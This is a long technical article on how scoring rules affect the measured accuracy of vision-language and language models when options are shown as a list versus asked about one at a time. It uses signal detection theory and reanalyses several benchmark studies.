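For a four-option item, asking about each option separately takes four prompts, the same number as circular evaluation. A single prompt with the full list saves more calls as the number of distractors grows. TemporalBench has 2,179 videos and 9,867 false captions. One full-list prompt per video would take 2,179 calls, the pairwise test takes 9,867, and a yes/no test of every caption would take 12,046.

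Every call includes the image or video again, which usually makes up most of the input. Total computation therefore rises almost in proportion to the number of calls, unless the system can save and reuse the processed video. Running the calls in parallel can limit the increase in waiting time, and Hu and Liu's fallback adds only one more round.

### What the same format revealed about students

Teachers have long used a similar format, called multiple true-false, in which a question comes with several statements and the student marks each one true or false. Couch, Hubbard and Brassil (2018), in *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format*, compared it with multiple choice in a university biology course's exams. They analysed the answers of 194 students to 36 questions, each with one true and three false statements. Each question appeared with identical wording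 as multiple choice on one version of the exam and as multiple true-false on the other, and each version used each format for half of the questions.

| Option | Chosen in multiple choice | Marked true |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 67% | 81% |
| Most popular distractor | 20% | 39% |
| Second distractor | 9% | 31% |
| Third distractor | 4% | 23% |

On average, 67% of students chose the correct option in multiple choice, but only 36% judged all four statements correctly. On one question about enzymes, the figures were 95% and 49%. Couch and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the students who pick the right option probably misunderstand at least one of the others. Multiple-choice answers don't reveal these misunderstandings because students can mark only one option.

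Some of the difference could have other causes. A student who guesses at random is less likely to mark every true-false statement correctly than to pick the right option in a multiple-choice item. Students may also tend to mark statements true, as a 1941 study suggested. *Multiple-true-false questions reveal more thoroughly the complexity of student thinking* (2019) tested these explanations by fitting a statistical model to the same exam answers. Adding purely random guessing did not improve the fit. The model included a small bias towards marking two statements true, and to fit about seven of the questions it also needed a group of students who believed both the correct option and the most popular wrong one.

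The estimated share of students who understood all four statements was close to the share who judged all four correctly, and well below the multiple-choice score. This supports using correct judgments on all four statements as the better measure of complete understanding. But the researchers estimated understanding from the exam answers themselves, without a separate test, so this is not independent proof.

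The comparison with vision-language models also has limits. The students could see all four statements together, much like the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The exams also included questions with two or three true statements, so students could not assume that exactly one was true. Couch and colleagues recommend ordinary multiple choice when the options exclude one another, since accepting one then settles the rest. This is less of a problem when each option has its own prompt. A model that answers yes to both "exactly two slices" and "exactly three slices" has contradicted itself, and the evaluator can count how often this happens.

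Couch and colleagues prefer partial credit for classroom use. They cite earlier research in which giving credit only for a fully correct pattern made test scores less reliable, because a student with one mistake gets the same score as a student with four. The students in their experiment averaged 72% with partial credit and 36% with credit only for the full pattern. But a student who marked every statement in those 36 questions false would have scored 75% with partial credit.

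## How much of a drop the scoring rule causes by itself

The biology students averaged 72% or 36% on the same answers, depending on how the researchers marked them. The same can happen with vision-language models. Replacing a full-list prompt with a yes/no question about each option usually changes the scoring rule too, and the new rule can more than halve the score of a model that never used a shortcut. A lower score on the separate questions is therefore not enough to show that the list was helping the model.

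To separate the two causes, the evaluator needs to know what a model without shortcuts would score under each rule. The evaluator can estimate this with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements such as whether a faint sound was present.

### Evidence and the threshold for yes

Suppose that a model assigns each option a strength of evidence, a number that is higher the better the option seems to fit the image. True options usually get more evidence than false ones, but when the picture is blurred, the false option "two slices" may get more than the true option "three slices". In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence for false options follows a bell curve centred on 0, and the evidence for true options follows a bell curve of the same width centred on $d'$ ("d-prime"), measured in standard deviations of either curve. The sensitivity, $d'$, measures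 how well the model tells true options from false ones. When it is 0, the curves coincide and the model can only guess.

To answer yes or no, the model also needs a threshold $t$, and it says yes whenever the evidence is above it. Let $H$ be the share of true options that the model accepts and $F$ the share of false ones. Then

$$H = \Phi(d' - t), \qquad F = \Phi(-t), \qquad d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $z$ is the reverse calculation. A lower threshold raises both $H$ and $F$ and leaves $d'$ as it was.

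Two models can have the same sensitivity and very different thresholds. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, showed models a video clip and then a single frame, and asked whether the frame had appeared in the clip. Qwen2.5-72B said yes to 57% of the frames that had appeared and to 37% of those that had not. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 83% and 67%. Both pairs give a $d'$ of 0.51. If the two models judged four-option items at these rates, with independent errors, their exact-pattern scores would be

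$$0.57 \times 0.63^3 \approx 14\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.83 \times 0.33^3 \approx 3\%$$

The test had only 60 clips per model, so the match in $d'$ may be partly luck, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

The threshold also affects ordinary accuracy. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models whether two photographs showed the same animal. On randomly chosen pairs, Qwen3-VL-32B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B had similar sensitivities, 0.70 and 0.66, but their accuracies were 63.6% and 55.9%.

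All this assumes that changing the prompt can move the threshold without changing the sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on language models that judged texts and found it approximately true. The threshold depended on both the model and the prompt. When the prompt stated how common one class of text was, the answers of one post-trained Gemma model shifted about twice as far with one wording as with another. The wording of a yes/no question can therefore change the exact-pattern score.

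### One model under several scoring rules

When a model picks from a list of $m$ options, the theory assumes that it takes the one with the most evidence. It is right if the true option beats all $m-1$ false ones. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, give the probability as

$$P_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\, \Phi(x)^{m-1}\, dx$$

Here $\varphi(x-d')$ is the height of the true option's bell curve at evidence $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{m-1}$ is the probability that every false option falls below $x$. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, found an approximation that needs no integral. For four options it is

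$$P_4 \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d' - 0.839}{1.255}\right)$$

and it is accurate to about 0.2 percentage points. For the reverse step, from a score to $d'$, R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* describes a ready-made function.

A model with $d' = 1$ and no shortcuts scores 55% on a four-option list. When it is asked about each option separately, with a neutral threshold halfway between the two curves, it judges 69% of statements correctly, whether they are true or false. It gets all four right only $0.69^4$, or 23%, of the time. The highest-yes score, which ignores the threshold and takes the option with the most evidence, is again 55%.

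Next, lower the threshold until the model accepts 95% of true options. It then also accepts 74% of false ones, and has to reject three of them to pass an item:

$$0.95 \times 0.26^3 \approx 2\%$$

The third column of results below uses the threshold that gives this model its best possible exact-pattern score, at about $t = 1.05$.

| For a model with $d' = 1$ | Neutral threshold | Low threshold | Best threshold for the exact pattern |
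|---|---|---|---|
| True options accepted | 69% | 95% | 48% |
| False options accepted | 31% | 74% | 15% |
| Single-statement accuracy | 69% | 43% | 76% |
| Exact-pattern score | 23% | 2% | 30% |
| Highest-yes score | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Four-option list | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every cell. An evaluator who published only the list score and the exact-pattern score would report a drop of 25 to 53 points, and might well attribute the drop to a shortcut that does not exist.

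Subtracting chance does not solve the problem. A list score of 55% is 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while an exact-pattern score of 23% is only 18% of the way. Nor is the drop confined to weak models:

| $d'$ | List or highest yes | Exact pattern, neutral threshold | Exact pattern, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 13% | 19% |
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 30% |
| 2 | 82% | 50% | 56% |
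| 3 | 96% | 76% | 79% |

The highest-yes score offers a way out. It has the same chance level as the list and comes from the same prompts as the exact-pattern score. It can never be lower than the exact-pattern score, because a model that says yes only to the correct option has also given that option the highest probability of "yes". The evaluator can therefore split the drop in two:

$$\text{list} - \text{exact pattern} = (\text{list} - \text{highest yes}) + (\text{highest yes} - \text{exact pattern})$$

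Suppose a model scores 70% when it picks from the list of options. When it is asked about each option separately, it scores 58% if its answer is the option with the highest score for "yes", and 20% if it must say "yes" to the correct option and "no" to all the others. The scoring rule accounts for 38 points of the 50-point drop from 70% to 20%. Only the other 12 could come from losing a shortcut in the option list, and some of those may come from rewording the options as statements.

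The formula for the list also assumes that the model does not favour any slot. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) notes that the standard theory cannot readily handle such preferences among more than two options. It is safer to average the list score over all rotations before comparing it with anything else.

### The fall from 75.7% to 38.5% on TemporalBench

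GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy and multiple binary accuracy on TemporalBench are a real example of this. Both scores come from the same answers, so the difference between them, which Cai and colleagues call a "huge gap", cannot be due to the model losing a cue.

The size of the fall is also about what the rule should produce. If every video had the average of about 4.5 distractors and errors were independent, GPT-4o would win every pair on

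$$0.757^{4.53} \approx 28\%$$

of the videos. This is too low because, as with the chance level, videos with few distractors raise the average. The published chance level of 9.5% limits how much the number of distractors can vary. With between one and 15 distractors per video, the prediction rises to somewhere between 31% and 36%.

The observed 38.5% is slightly higher still, probably because errors are not independent. All the pairs for one video share the same correct caption, so a model that recognizes what happens in the video will tend to get several pairs right together. In the extreme case, the evidence for each caption stays fixed from one prompt to the next. The correct caption then wins every pair only if it has the most evidence of all the captions, so the list formula applies and gives at least 46%. GPT-4o's result falls between this case and the case of independent errors, so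 the scoring rule is enough to explain the whole difference.

The human results support this reading. People got 89.7% of individual pairs right, but they got every pair right on only 67.9% of the videos, a drop of 22 points. The rule also makes GPT-4o seem further behind people. It trails them by 14 points on individual pairs and by 29 points on multiple binary accuracy, although both scores are calculated from the same answers.

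Checking whether GPT-4o lost a shortcut would require its score on a full list of options with the video. Its pairwise accuracy corresponds to a $d'$ of 0.985, close to that of the model in the worked example, so it should get about 55% with four options if it gets no help from the list. A score well above that would suggest that the list contains clues to the answer.

### How much the list gave away without the video

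That comparison is possible for GPT-4o without the video, because Cai and colleagues ran both formats. Shown only two captions, the model chose the true one 67.7% of the time. In the two-option case the list formula reduces to $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, so

$$d' = \sqrt{2} \times z(0.677) \approx 0.65$$

A model with this sensitivity should score about 44% on a list of four. GPT-4o scored 83.3%, about 39 points higher, and that difference is an estimate of how much it gained from seeing the options together. Cai and colleagues do not report this estimate, which is calculated from the published scores. To reach 83.3% without a list cue, GPT-4o would have needed a $d'$ of about 2.05, and would then have chosen correctly in about 93% of the pairs.

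The first assumption behind the 44% figure is that both bell curves have the same width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three text-only models, using the probability each model gave to its own answers to factual questions. The evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. With the most unequal widths Cacioli found, the prediction for GPT-4o rises from 44% to about 53%.

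The formula also treats the evidence for the three distractors as independent, although all three are edits of one caption. If a model tends to rate all three as plausible or all three as implausible, the list is easier than the formula predicts.

One limit on the list score requires neither assumption. To win on a list, the true caption has to beat every distractor, including any one that might have appeared alone with it. So if the model judges each caption independently of the others, its list score cannot be higher than its average pairwise score on the same captions. GPT-4o would then have scored at most 67.7%. It scored 83.3%, so at least 15.6 points came from the comparison between options.

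Even this limit could fail in two ways. The two scores may come from different samples of captions, one easier than the other. A preference for option A or B would also lower the pairwise score without changing the model's ability to recognize the true caption. Neither seems likely to explain a difference this large, especially as GPT-4o chose the true caption only 17.7% of the time when a false caption was the central one. That is 26 points below the 44% that the formula predicts, so the option list can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

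The estimate is rough, and conversions between less similar formats can be far worse. Cacioli found a $d'$ of 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the confidence scores, but the same model got 97.5% of four-option questions right, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 3.31. A cue in the option lists could explain some of the gap. But the wrong answers used for the confidence scores were the model's own, and a model probably has more trouble rejecting its own mistakes than distractors that somebody else chose.

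### Choosing, verifying and producing an answer

People often expect scores to fall in a fixed order as a test moves from a list to separate statements and then to free answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue for this order on the grounds that choosing an answer is no harder than verifying one. Anyone who can verify answers perfectly can also choose perfectly, by checking each option and returning the one that passes. The reverse is not true, because someone who can only choose relies on one of the options being right and can't tell whether a single option is false.

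Similarly, anyone who can produce the right answer can verify a proposed one by comparing the two, provided the question has only one right answer and there is a reliable way to recognise that answer in different words. When a question has many right answers, producing one can be easier than verifying one. It is easy to name something in a photograph of a kitchen, but it can be hard to say whether the grey shape in the corner is a tin opener. Chandak and colleagues give a mathematical example. It is easy to write down two networks with different structures, since giving them different numbers of links is enough, but checking whether two given networks differ in structure can be very hard. Some questions with many right answers are still easy both to answer and to verify, such as naming an odd number.

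The argument is about perfect solvers, and it does not determine whether an imperfect model will score higher on choosing or on verifying. The model with $d' = 1$ chooses correctly on 55% of lists and verifies 69% of single statements correctly, so choosing looks harder. That order reverses under exact-pattern scoring, which requires every statement in an item to be judged correctly, because the model then gets only 23% of items right. A real model can also do worse on the list than on separate statements if it strongly prefers one slot.

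The same problem affects the comparison between verifying and producing answers. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored about 50% by exact pattern, about 52% with free answers, and much higher on multiple choice. On a four-option item, judging each statement correctly 84% of the time is enough for an exact-pattern score of 50%, so the similarity of the first two scores does not show that verifying is as hard for the model as producing.

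Although the totals were similar, the results also differed on individual questions. Chandak and colleagues measured how well each method's result agreed with whether the model's free answer to the same question was right, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The exact pattern reached 0.43 and ordinary multiple choice 0.26, so separate statements were the better substitute for free answers. However, they still often passed a model on questions it got wrong in free answers, or failed it on questions it got right.

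Other experiments compare verifying and producing more directly. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 described a wall clock that wasn't in the image, then correctly answered no when asked whether the image contained a clock. Checking its descriptions of 500 photographs this way reduced the share with an invented object from 49% to 36%. *When to Rethink* (2026) used a separate VLM to accept or reject each answer to visual questions, and each rejection led to a new attempt. This consistently raised final accuracy, and stronger judges raised it more.

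The advantage of checking answers over giving them may depend on the model and the task. *UQ* (2025) reports that, on hard questions, stronger models improved faster at checking answers than at giving them. But random guessing gives different accuracies on the two tasks, and a judge that rejects every answer does well when most of them are wrong. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study in which Qwen-2 showed no gap between the two on factual questions, and another in which models sometimes seemed better at giving answers than at checking them.

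Rayeed and colleagues found the largest difference between multiple-choice and free-answer scores. They asked 18 models for the common names of organisms, using the same photographs and the same correct names in both formats. The models averaged 64.5% with four options and 3.9% with no options. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't retrieve it unprompted.

The number of competing names could explain most of that fall, even if the models have no separate problem with retrieval. A score of 64.5% with four options corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.3. If a free answer is a choice among 1,000 names that the model might give, the same formula and $d'$ predict a score of about 3%. This is only a rough check, because it treats 18 models of different ability as one and assumes that the other names are as easy to reject as the listed distractors, which came from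 the same biological class.

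## What happened when both formats were run on the same items

A few researchers have given vision-language models the same items as a full list and as separate yes/no questions. Tan and colleagues got lower scores from the separate questions, Hu and Liu got higher ones, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues got both. Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring rules:

| Task | Model | Scoring of the separate answers | Full list | Separate questions |
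|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes to the correct option only | 65.5% | 51.7% |
| Bird's order, family, genus and species, all right | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes to the correct option only, at every level | 43.8% | 16.2% |
| Bird descriptions, all short | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Highest yes | 61.0% | 51.3% |
| Bird descriptions, only the correct one short | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Highest yes | 26.6% | 62.8% |
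| Object that a phrase describes | GPT-4o | The only option marked True, otherwise a list | 62.1% | 71.7% |
| Direction between two places on a map | GPT-4o | The only option marked True, otherwise a list | 78.3% | 84.5% |

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the effects may differ for current ones.

### Bird species, with exactly one yes

Tan and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B photographs of 200 bird species and asked for each bird's order, family, genus and species. This took four prompts per photograph with the list and 16 with separate questions. They used the exact-pattern score at each level. (The description of the method also mentions a majority vote with the answer to the ordinary list, but the stated rule does not use one.)

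Species accuracy fell by 13.8 points. The share of photographs with all four levels right, which Tan and colleagues call hierarchical consistency, fell by 27.5 points. They report these losses as roughly 13% and 27%, but relative to the list scores they are 21% and 63%.

The scoring rule could explain the whole fall in species accuracy. Suppose the model recognised the species on 54% of the items and guessed evenly on the rest. It would score 65.5% on the list, because a quarter of its guesses would be right. Under the exact-pattern rule, it would score 54%, plus at most five points for patterns it guessed correctly. The observed score of 51.7% is close to that. If the model instead has graded evidence for each option, as signal detection theory assumes, a list score of 65.5% predicts an exact-pattern score of no more than 39%. By that standard, the model did better on the separate questions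 than its list score predicts.

Hierarchical consistency fell further because it multiplies the losses. The published averages over the four levels imply that accuracy on order, family and genus fell from about 86% to 67%. If errors at different levels were independent, the chance of getting all four right would be

$$0.86^3 \times 0.655 \approx 42\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.67^3 \times 0.517 \approx 16\%$$

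These are close to the actual scores of 43.8% and 16.2%. No single level lost 27 points or anything near it on average.

Tan and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing alternatives, which can guide an uncertain model towards the correct option. That is plausible for the order and family questions, where a model may be uncertain what a Latin name covers but able to rule out the other three options. To test this, an evaluator would need the highest-yes score, or at least the share of items where the model answered yes to no option and the share where it answered yes to several, but Tan and colleagues published none of these.

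The two formats may also differ in how much a model reasons before it answers. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told six text-only models to answer without reasoning. The models still wrote out some reasoning, least often on yes/no questions, more often on multiple choice and most often on open questions. Stricter instructions had little effect on accuracy for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so the difference in reasoning probably explains only a small part of most differences between the two formats. Recording reply length in both formats is still worthwhile.

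### Option length, with the highest yes

Atabuzzaman and colleagues used the highest-yes score, so their comparison avoids most of this problem. They reran their length experiment in yes/no form with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B.

For Qwen on birds with the species named, asking about each option separately seems to have nearly removed the effect of option length. The list score was 50.7% when only the correct option was short and 93.9% when only the correct option was long. With separate questions, the scores were 69.1% and 70.4%. The paper compares the 69.1% with a list score of 26.6%, a difference of 42.5 points, but the 26.6% comes from the items without species names. Compared with the 50.7% list score for the items with species names, the gain is 18.4 points.

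In the other conditions, the separate questions often reversed the preference for long options. These are the differences between the score when only the correct option was long and the score when only the correct option was short:

| Items | Model | Full list | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +66.8 points | -17.1 points |
| Birds, no names | InternVL2.5-8B | +50.5 points | -23.1 points |
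| Birds, with names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +43.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Birds, with names | InternVL2.5-8B | +49.1 points | +16.9 points |
| Dogs, no names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +57.7 points | +8.3 points |
| Dogs, no names | InternVL2.5-8B | +41.5 points | -40.8 points |
| Dogs, with names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +34.5 points | -15.5 points |
| Dogs, with names | InternVL2.5-8B | +35.7 points | -23.2 points |

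In five of the eight rows, the models did better when the correct option was short, probably because a long statement contains more details that might not match the photograph. A model that has low confidence about a wing's colour can answer yes more confidently to a short description that omits the wing, even if it describes the wrong bird. InternVL's bias on dogs without names was almost as large with separate questions as with the list, but in the opposite direction.

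This makes it harder to interpret a drop on a benchmark whose correct options are usually the longest. On birds without names, Qwen scored 93.4% with the list and 45.7% with separate questions when only the correct option was long. When all the options were long, it scored 64.9% and 58.4%. The 47.7-point drop therefore has three parts:

$$\underbrace{93.4 - 64.9}_{28.5} + \underbrace{64.9 - 58.4}_{6.5} + \underbrace{58.4 - 45.7}_{12.7} = 47.7$$

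The 28.5 points are the model's gain on the list when the distractors were shorter. The 6.5 points are the loss from asking separate questions when length is no clue to the answer, and the 12.7 points are a new penalty for being the only long statement. Attributing the whole drop to the lost shortcut would overstate the shortcut's size.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues' 16 comparisons with options of equal length are the most useful for comparing the formats. They tested two models on birds and dogs, with and without names, and with options that were all long or all short. The models scored lower on separate questions in 14 of the comparisons, and the average drop over all 16 was 4.3 points. InternVL gained about two points in the other two, both on birds with names, but gains that small could be chance in samples of 1,000 photographs.

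The scoring rule cannot explain this loss. Models may be less able to find the detail that matters, such as the colour of the beak, when they cannot compare the four descriptions side by side. Some of the loss could also come from losing a shortcut, since a model that sees all the options together can rule out weak distractors even when the options are equally long.

### Gains when conflicts go back to a list

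Hu and Liu's best-known test uses three benchmarks, RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, in which a model must find the object a phrase describes, such as "the red mug on the left". An object detector first draws boxes around the candidates. In the list version, the model gets all the boxes together and picks one. In the separate version, it gets one box at a time and answers True or False. If it answers True for exactly one box, that box is its choice. If it answers True for several, it picks from a list of those, and if it answers True for none, it picks from a list of all the boxes.

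Liu and Hu (2025), in *Zero-Shot Referring Expression Comprehension via Vision-Language True/False Verification*, report the same test with GPT-5 as well as LLaVA, an older open model. The two papers have the same authors and share some results, so they are not independent evidence. In each cell, the list score comes first:

| Benchmark | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 34.7% → 44.6% | 62.1% → 71.7% | 70.1% → 79.3% |
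| RefCOCO+ | 34.6% → 42.3% | 59.6% → 67.1% | 66.7% → 74.2% |
| RefCOCOg | 44.4% → 50.7% | 62.2% → 64.8% | 69.7% → 72.4% |

The gains are smallest on RefCOCOg, where the detector proposed about 2.5 boxes per item instead of five. This fits the paper's explanation that extra boxes distract the model.

For GPT-4o on RefCOCO, Hu and Liu also broke the results down by the number of boxes marked True:

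| Boxes marked True | Share of items | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy with their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 41.0% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| Several | 45.5% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| None | 11.0% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

The remaining 2.5% of items had no valid box. Of the 9.6-point gain, only about 3.4 points came from items that the True/False answers alone settled. The other 6.1 came from items where the model still had to choose from a list, but the list had an average of 4.2 boxes instead of 7.0.

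The rule that Tan and colleagues used would have turned this gain into a large loss. GPT-4o marked the right box, and no other, on

$$0.410 \times 0.808 \approx 33\%$$

of the items, compared with 62.1% for the list. The same True/False answers therefore show a gain of 10 points or a loss of 29, depending on what happens to items with no True or several.

The gain still shows that the model's evidence for a box changed between the prompts or that its answers varied at random, because changing the rule alone could not have produced it. If the strength of that evidence were the same whether the box appeared alone or with others, the method would always return the same answer as the list. A single True would go to the box with the most evidence, a group of Trues would include that box, and an item with no True would go back to the original list.

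Random variation seems to be a minor cause. Hu and Liu had GPT-4o answer the list three times and took a majority vote, which raised its RefCOCO score to 63.6%, only 1.5 points above its score with a single answer. A better explanation is that overlapping boxes clutter the picture. If so, the result may not carry over to ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the options are text and the picture stays the same.

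The map questions are closer to that case. They ask where one named place is relative to another and offer four compass directions. With separate questions, GPT-4o improved from 78.3% to 84.5%, while CogVLM, an open model, went from 25.5% to 31.3%, not far above chance. GPT-4o scored 78.7% when its answer was decided by a vote over five runs of the list. But every run used the same prompt, so the vote could not remove a preference for one slot in the list. Without a comparison with rotated lists, it is unclear whether the separate questions helped the model read the map or only removed a position bias.

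Liu and Hu also give a mathematical reason to expect a gain. Take one correct box and one distractor, which the model marks True with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $p$ be its accuracy when it chooses between the two. The accuracy of their method is then

$$A = q_1(1-q_2) + \left[q_1q_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\right]p$$

The first term covers items on which only the correct box gets a True, and the second covers items on which both boxes or neither box gets one, so the model has to choose. With $q_1 = 0.7$ and $q_2 = 0.3$, the total is $0.49 + 0.42p$, and the list would need an accuracy of about 84.5% to match it.

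The formula overstates the method's accuracy because it treats $p$ as the same on every item, when the items that go back to a list are the difficult ones. For GPT-4o, list accuracy was 72.4% where one box got a True and below 60% elsewhere. The formula also predicts a gain where there may be none. A model with these acceptance rates has a $d'$ of about 1.05 and should choose correctly between two boxes 77% of the time. The formula gives the combined method 81%, but the four extra points appear only if the model's choice adds evidence beyond its True/False answers.

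### How often models accept wrong options

The RefCOCO breakdown also gives a measure of yes-bias. On average, GPT-4o marked 2.3 of the roughly five boxes per item as True. If each item has only one right box, the model accepted at least a third of the wrong ones. The actual share may be slightly lower, because a detector sometimes draws two boxes around the same object.

On items with three distractors, that rate alone would limit the exact-pattern score to $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, if the errors were independent.

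Telling a model to be cautious can raise its True/False score. Hu and Liu tested GPT-4o on 150 jigsaw items that ask which of two tiles completes a picture, with "neither" as a third option. It scored 51.6% with the list and 52.8% with True/False questions. When they told it to answer False if uncertain, the True/False score rose to 56.8%. They ran each item eight times, but the narrow margins of error they report seem to cover only the variation between runs. With so few items, the five-point gain over the list is weak evidence about jigsaws in general.

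Some models make the opposite error and reject correct options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models, which read text and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. In one item, the question is which tennis player is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin, and which passages support the answer. The two relevant passages give the players' dates of birth. When asked about each passage separately, all three models gave both passages a probability of yes below 0.5, so they would have answered no to both.

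Across Munot's models and datasets, the best threshold for yes ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, so no single correction for yes-bias suits every test. An evaluator can set a threshold for each model on a separate set of items, but should use the same procedure for all models and report scores before and after the correction.

### The dispute over ARC Challenge

The strongest claim that considering each option separately understates a model's ability comes from text benchmarks. ARC Challenge is the harder part of a collection of school science questions. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, found that Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC Challenge when it considered each option separately and 93% when it saw all the options. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the same change raised its score from 48% to 89%.

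The list version compared the probabilities of the option letters. The separate version used cloze scoring, which compares how probable each option's wording is after the question, instead of asking a yes/no question about each option. An option may therefore get a low cloze score because its wording is awkward, even if the model would say yes when asked whether the option is right.

Borchmann argues that ARC Challenge looked difficult because of cloze scoring, which scores each option separately, and not because the questions were hard. Developers switched to showing models the full list of options without saying so, which made progress look faster than it was. Meta reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an improvement of 35.5 points. In Borchmann's reruns, Llama 3 70B led by 6.8 points when both models were tested with cloze scoring and by 11.7 points when both were given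 the list.

The method can change which model comes first. Llama 2 70B led Qwen 14B by 57.4% to 47.3% when each option was scored separately, but Qwen led by 86.6% to 79.6% when the options were presented as a list. These scores are not enough to determine whether separate scoring hid Qwen's knowledge or Qwen was better at using the list.

Borchmann recommends showing all the options for nearly all multiple-choice benchmarks, mainly because some questions need a comparison and because people taking such tests also see the list. This is a good argument against comparing a model's cloze score with a human multiple-choice score, but a weaker one for treating the list score as a better measure of ability, since shortcuts in the options would raise that score too. Borchmann acknowledges that a list may introduce position bias and make patterns easier to exploit, but thinks the benefits are greater.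 An options-only test on the same items would show how much of the 93% a model can reach without the question.

### Items that need a comparison

For some questions, whether an option is correct depends on the other options. Borchmann's example is "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", with "puppy" as one option. A puppy is the heaviest choice beside a chicken and a lizard, but not beside a horse. Other options can be judged on their own, such as whether a jar of pickles "contains only a solution".

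GPT-4o, given worked examples of both kinds, classified 31% of ARC Challenge and 21% of ARC Easy as needing the other options. These items cannot explain the whole difference between the methods. If Llama 3.1 had scored 25% on them with separate options and 100% with the list, its total would have risen by

$$0.31 \times 75 \approx 23 \text{ points}$$

The actual rise was 29 points, so at least six would have come from other questions.

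Visual benchmarks contain the same kind of item, although the picture sometimes supplies the comparison:

| Type of question | Example | Can a model judge one option alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criterion | Which hand is holding the knife? | Yes |
| Extreme in the whole picture | What is the tallest building in the picture? | Yes, because the picture shows the alternatives |
| Extreme among the options | Which of these is closest to the camera: the chair, the lamp or the table? | No, because something else in the room may be closer |
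| Best description | Which caption best describes the scene? | Only if every other caption is false |
| Nearest estimate | About how many people are in the crowd? | Only if the statement gives a margin |
| Most likely cause | Why is the child crying? | Rarely, because several causes may be plausible |

The chair question is easy to convert incorrectly. "The chair is the closest object to the camera" may be false because a plant that is not among the options is closer. "The chair is closer to the camera than the lamp and the table" is correct, but it puts the other options back into the prompt. A pairwise test suits this kind of item better, because the closest of the three objects is the one that is closer in both of its pairs.

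When a question asks for the best description, taking the option with the highest probability of "yes" as the model's answer is fairer than requiring the exact pattern of yes and no answers. A model can answer yes to "somebody preparing food" and still give "somebody slicing ginger" a higher probability. This method works only if the probabilities reflect how well each statement fits, and a vague but true statement may get a higher probability than a precise one.

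An evaluator who compares the two formats should label the items that require comparing options before running the models, and report the scores on those items separately. If asking about each option on its own lowers scores only on those items, the evaluator has learned little about shortcuts.

### Steadier scores and worse choices in decision models

Three studies from 2026 ran both formats on decision models, which are convenient here because they return a probability for every option. All the tests used text, so they show what can happen when a model can't see the other options, but not how large the effect is with images.

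In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on sorting bank customers' messages, other requests and news stories into categories. They started with the correct category and its strongest rival, then added a third option. If each option's score did not depend on the other options, adding an irrelevant one would not change the odds between the first two.

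On items where both original options were plausible, adding an unrelated news topic typically shifted the odds between them by a factor of about 1.2, even though the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer shifted the odds by a factor of up to about 1.7. When Rajput and colleagues instead asked a yes/no question about each option, adding options changed the ratio between the two yes probabilities by no more than about 2%.

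Although the yes/no scores were steadier, picking the option with the highest probability of yes was 8.7 points less accurate than letting Jev choose from the same options. With 128 options, the yes/no method was 69.3% accurate, compared with 84.9% for choosing from the list. Ties do not explain the gap, because the yes/no method was still about seven points behind when every tie received full credit. A badly placed threshold does not explain it either, because picking the highest probability does not use a threshold.

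Munot's results were similar on items with several correct options, where separate questions ought to have an advantage. The probabilities in a list must add up to one, so the correct options have to split that total, while separate questions allow each of them a high probability. For each format, Munot used the threshold that most often selected every correct option and no distractor. Separate questions did worse in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Jev on questions that need two supporting passages, the selection was exactly right 62% of the time with the list and 29% with separate questions.

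Part of that gap may come from the items. Rubin's date of birth does not show who is older without Sharapova's, so a model that sees only the passage about Rubin could reasonably doubt that it supports the answer. The one exception in Munot's results was the model Liquid d1 on legal cases, where the separate questions did better, 54% to 48%. Each option in those cases is an article that a court may or may not have found violated, which is easier to judge on its own.

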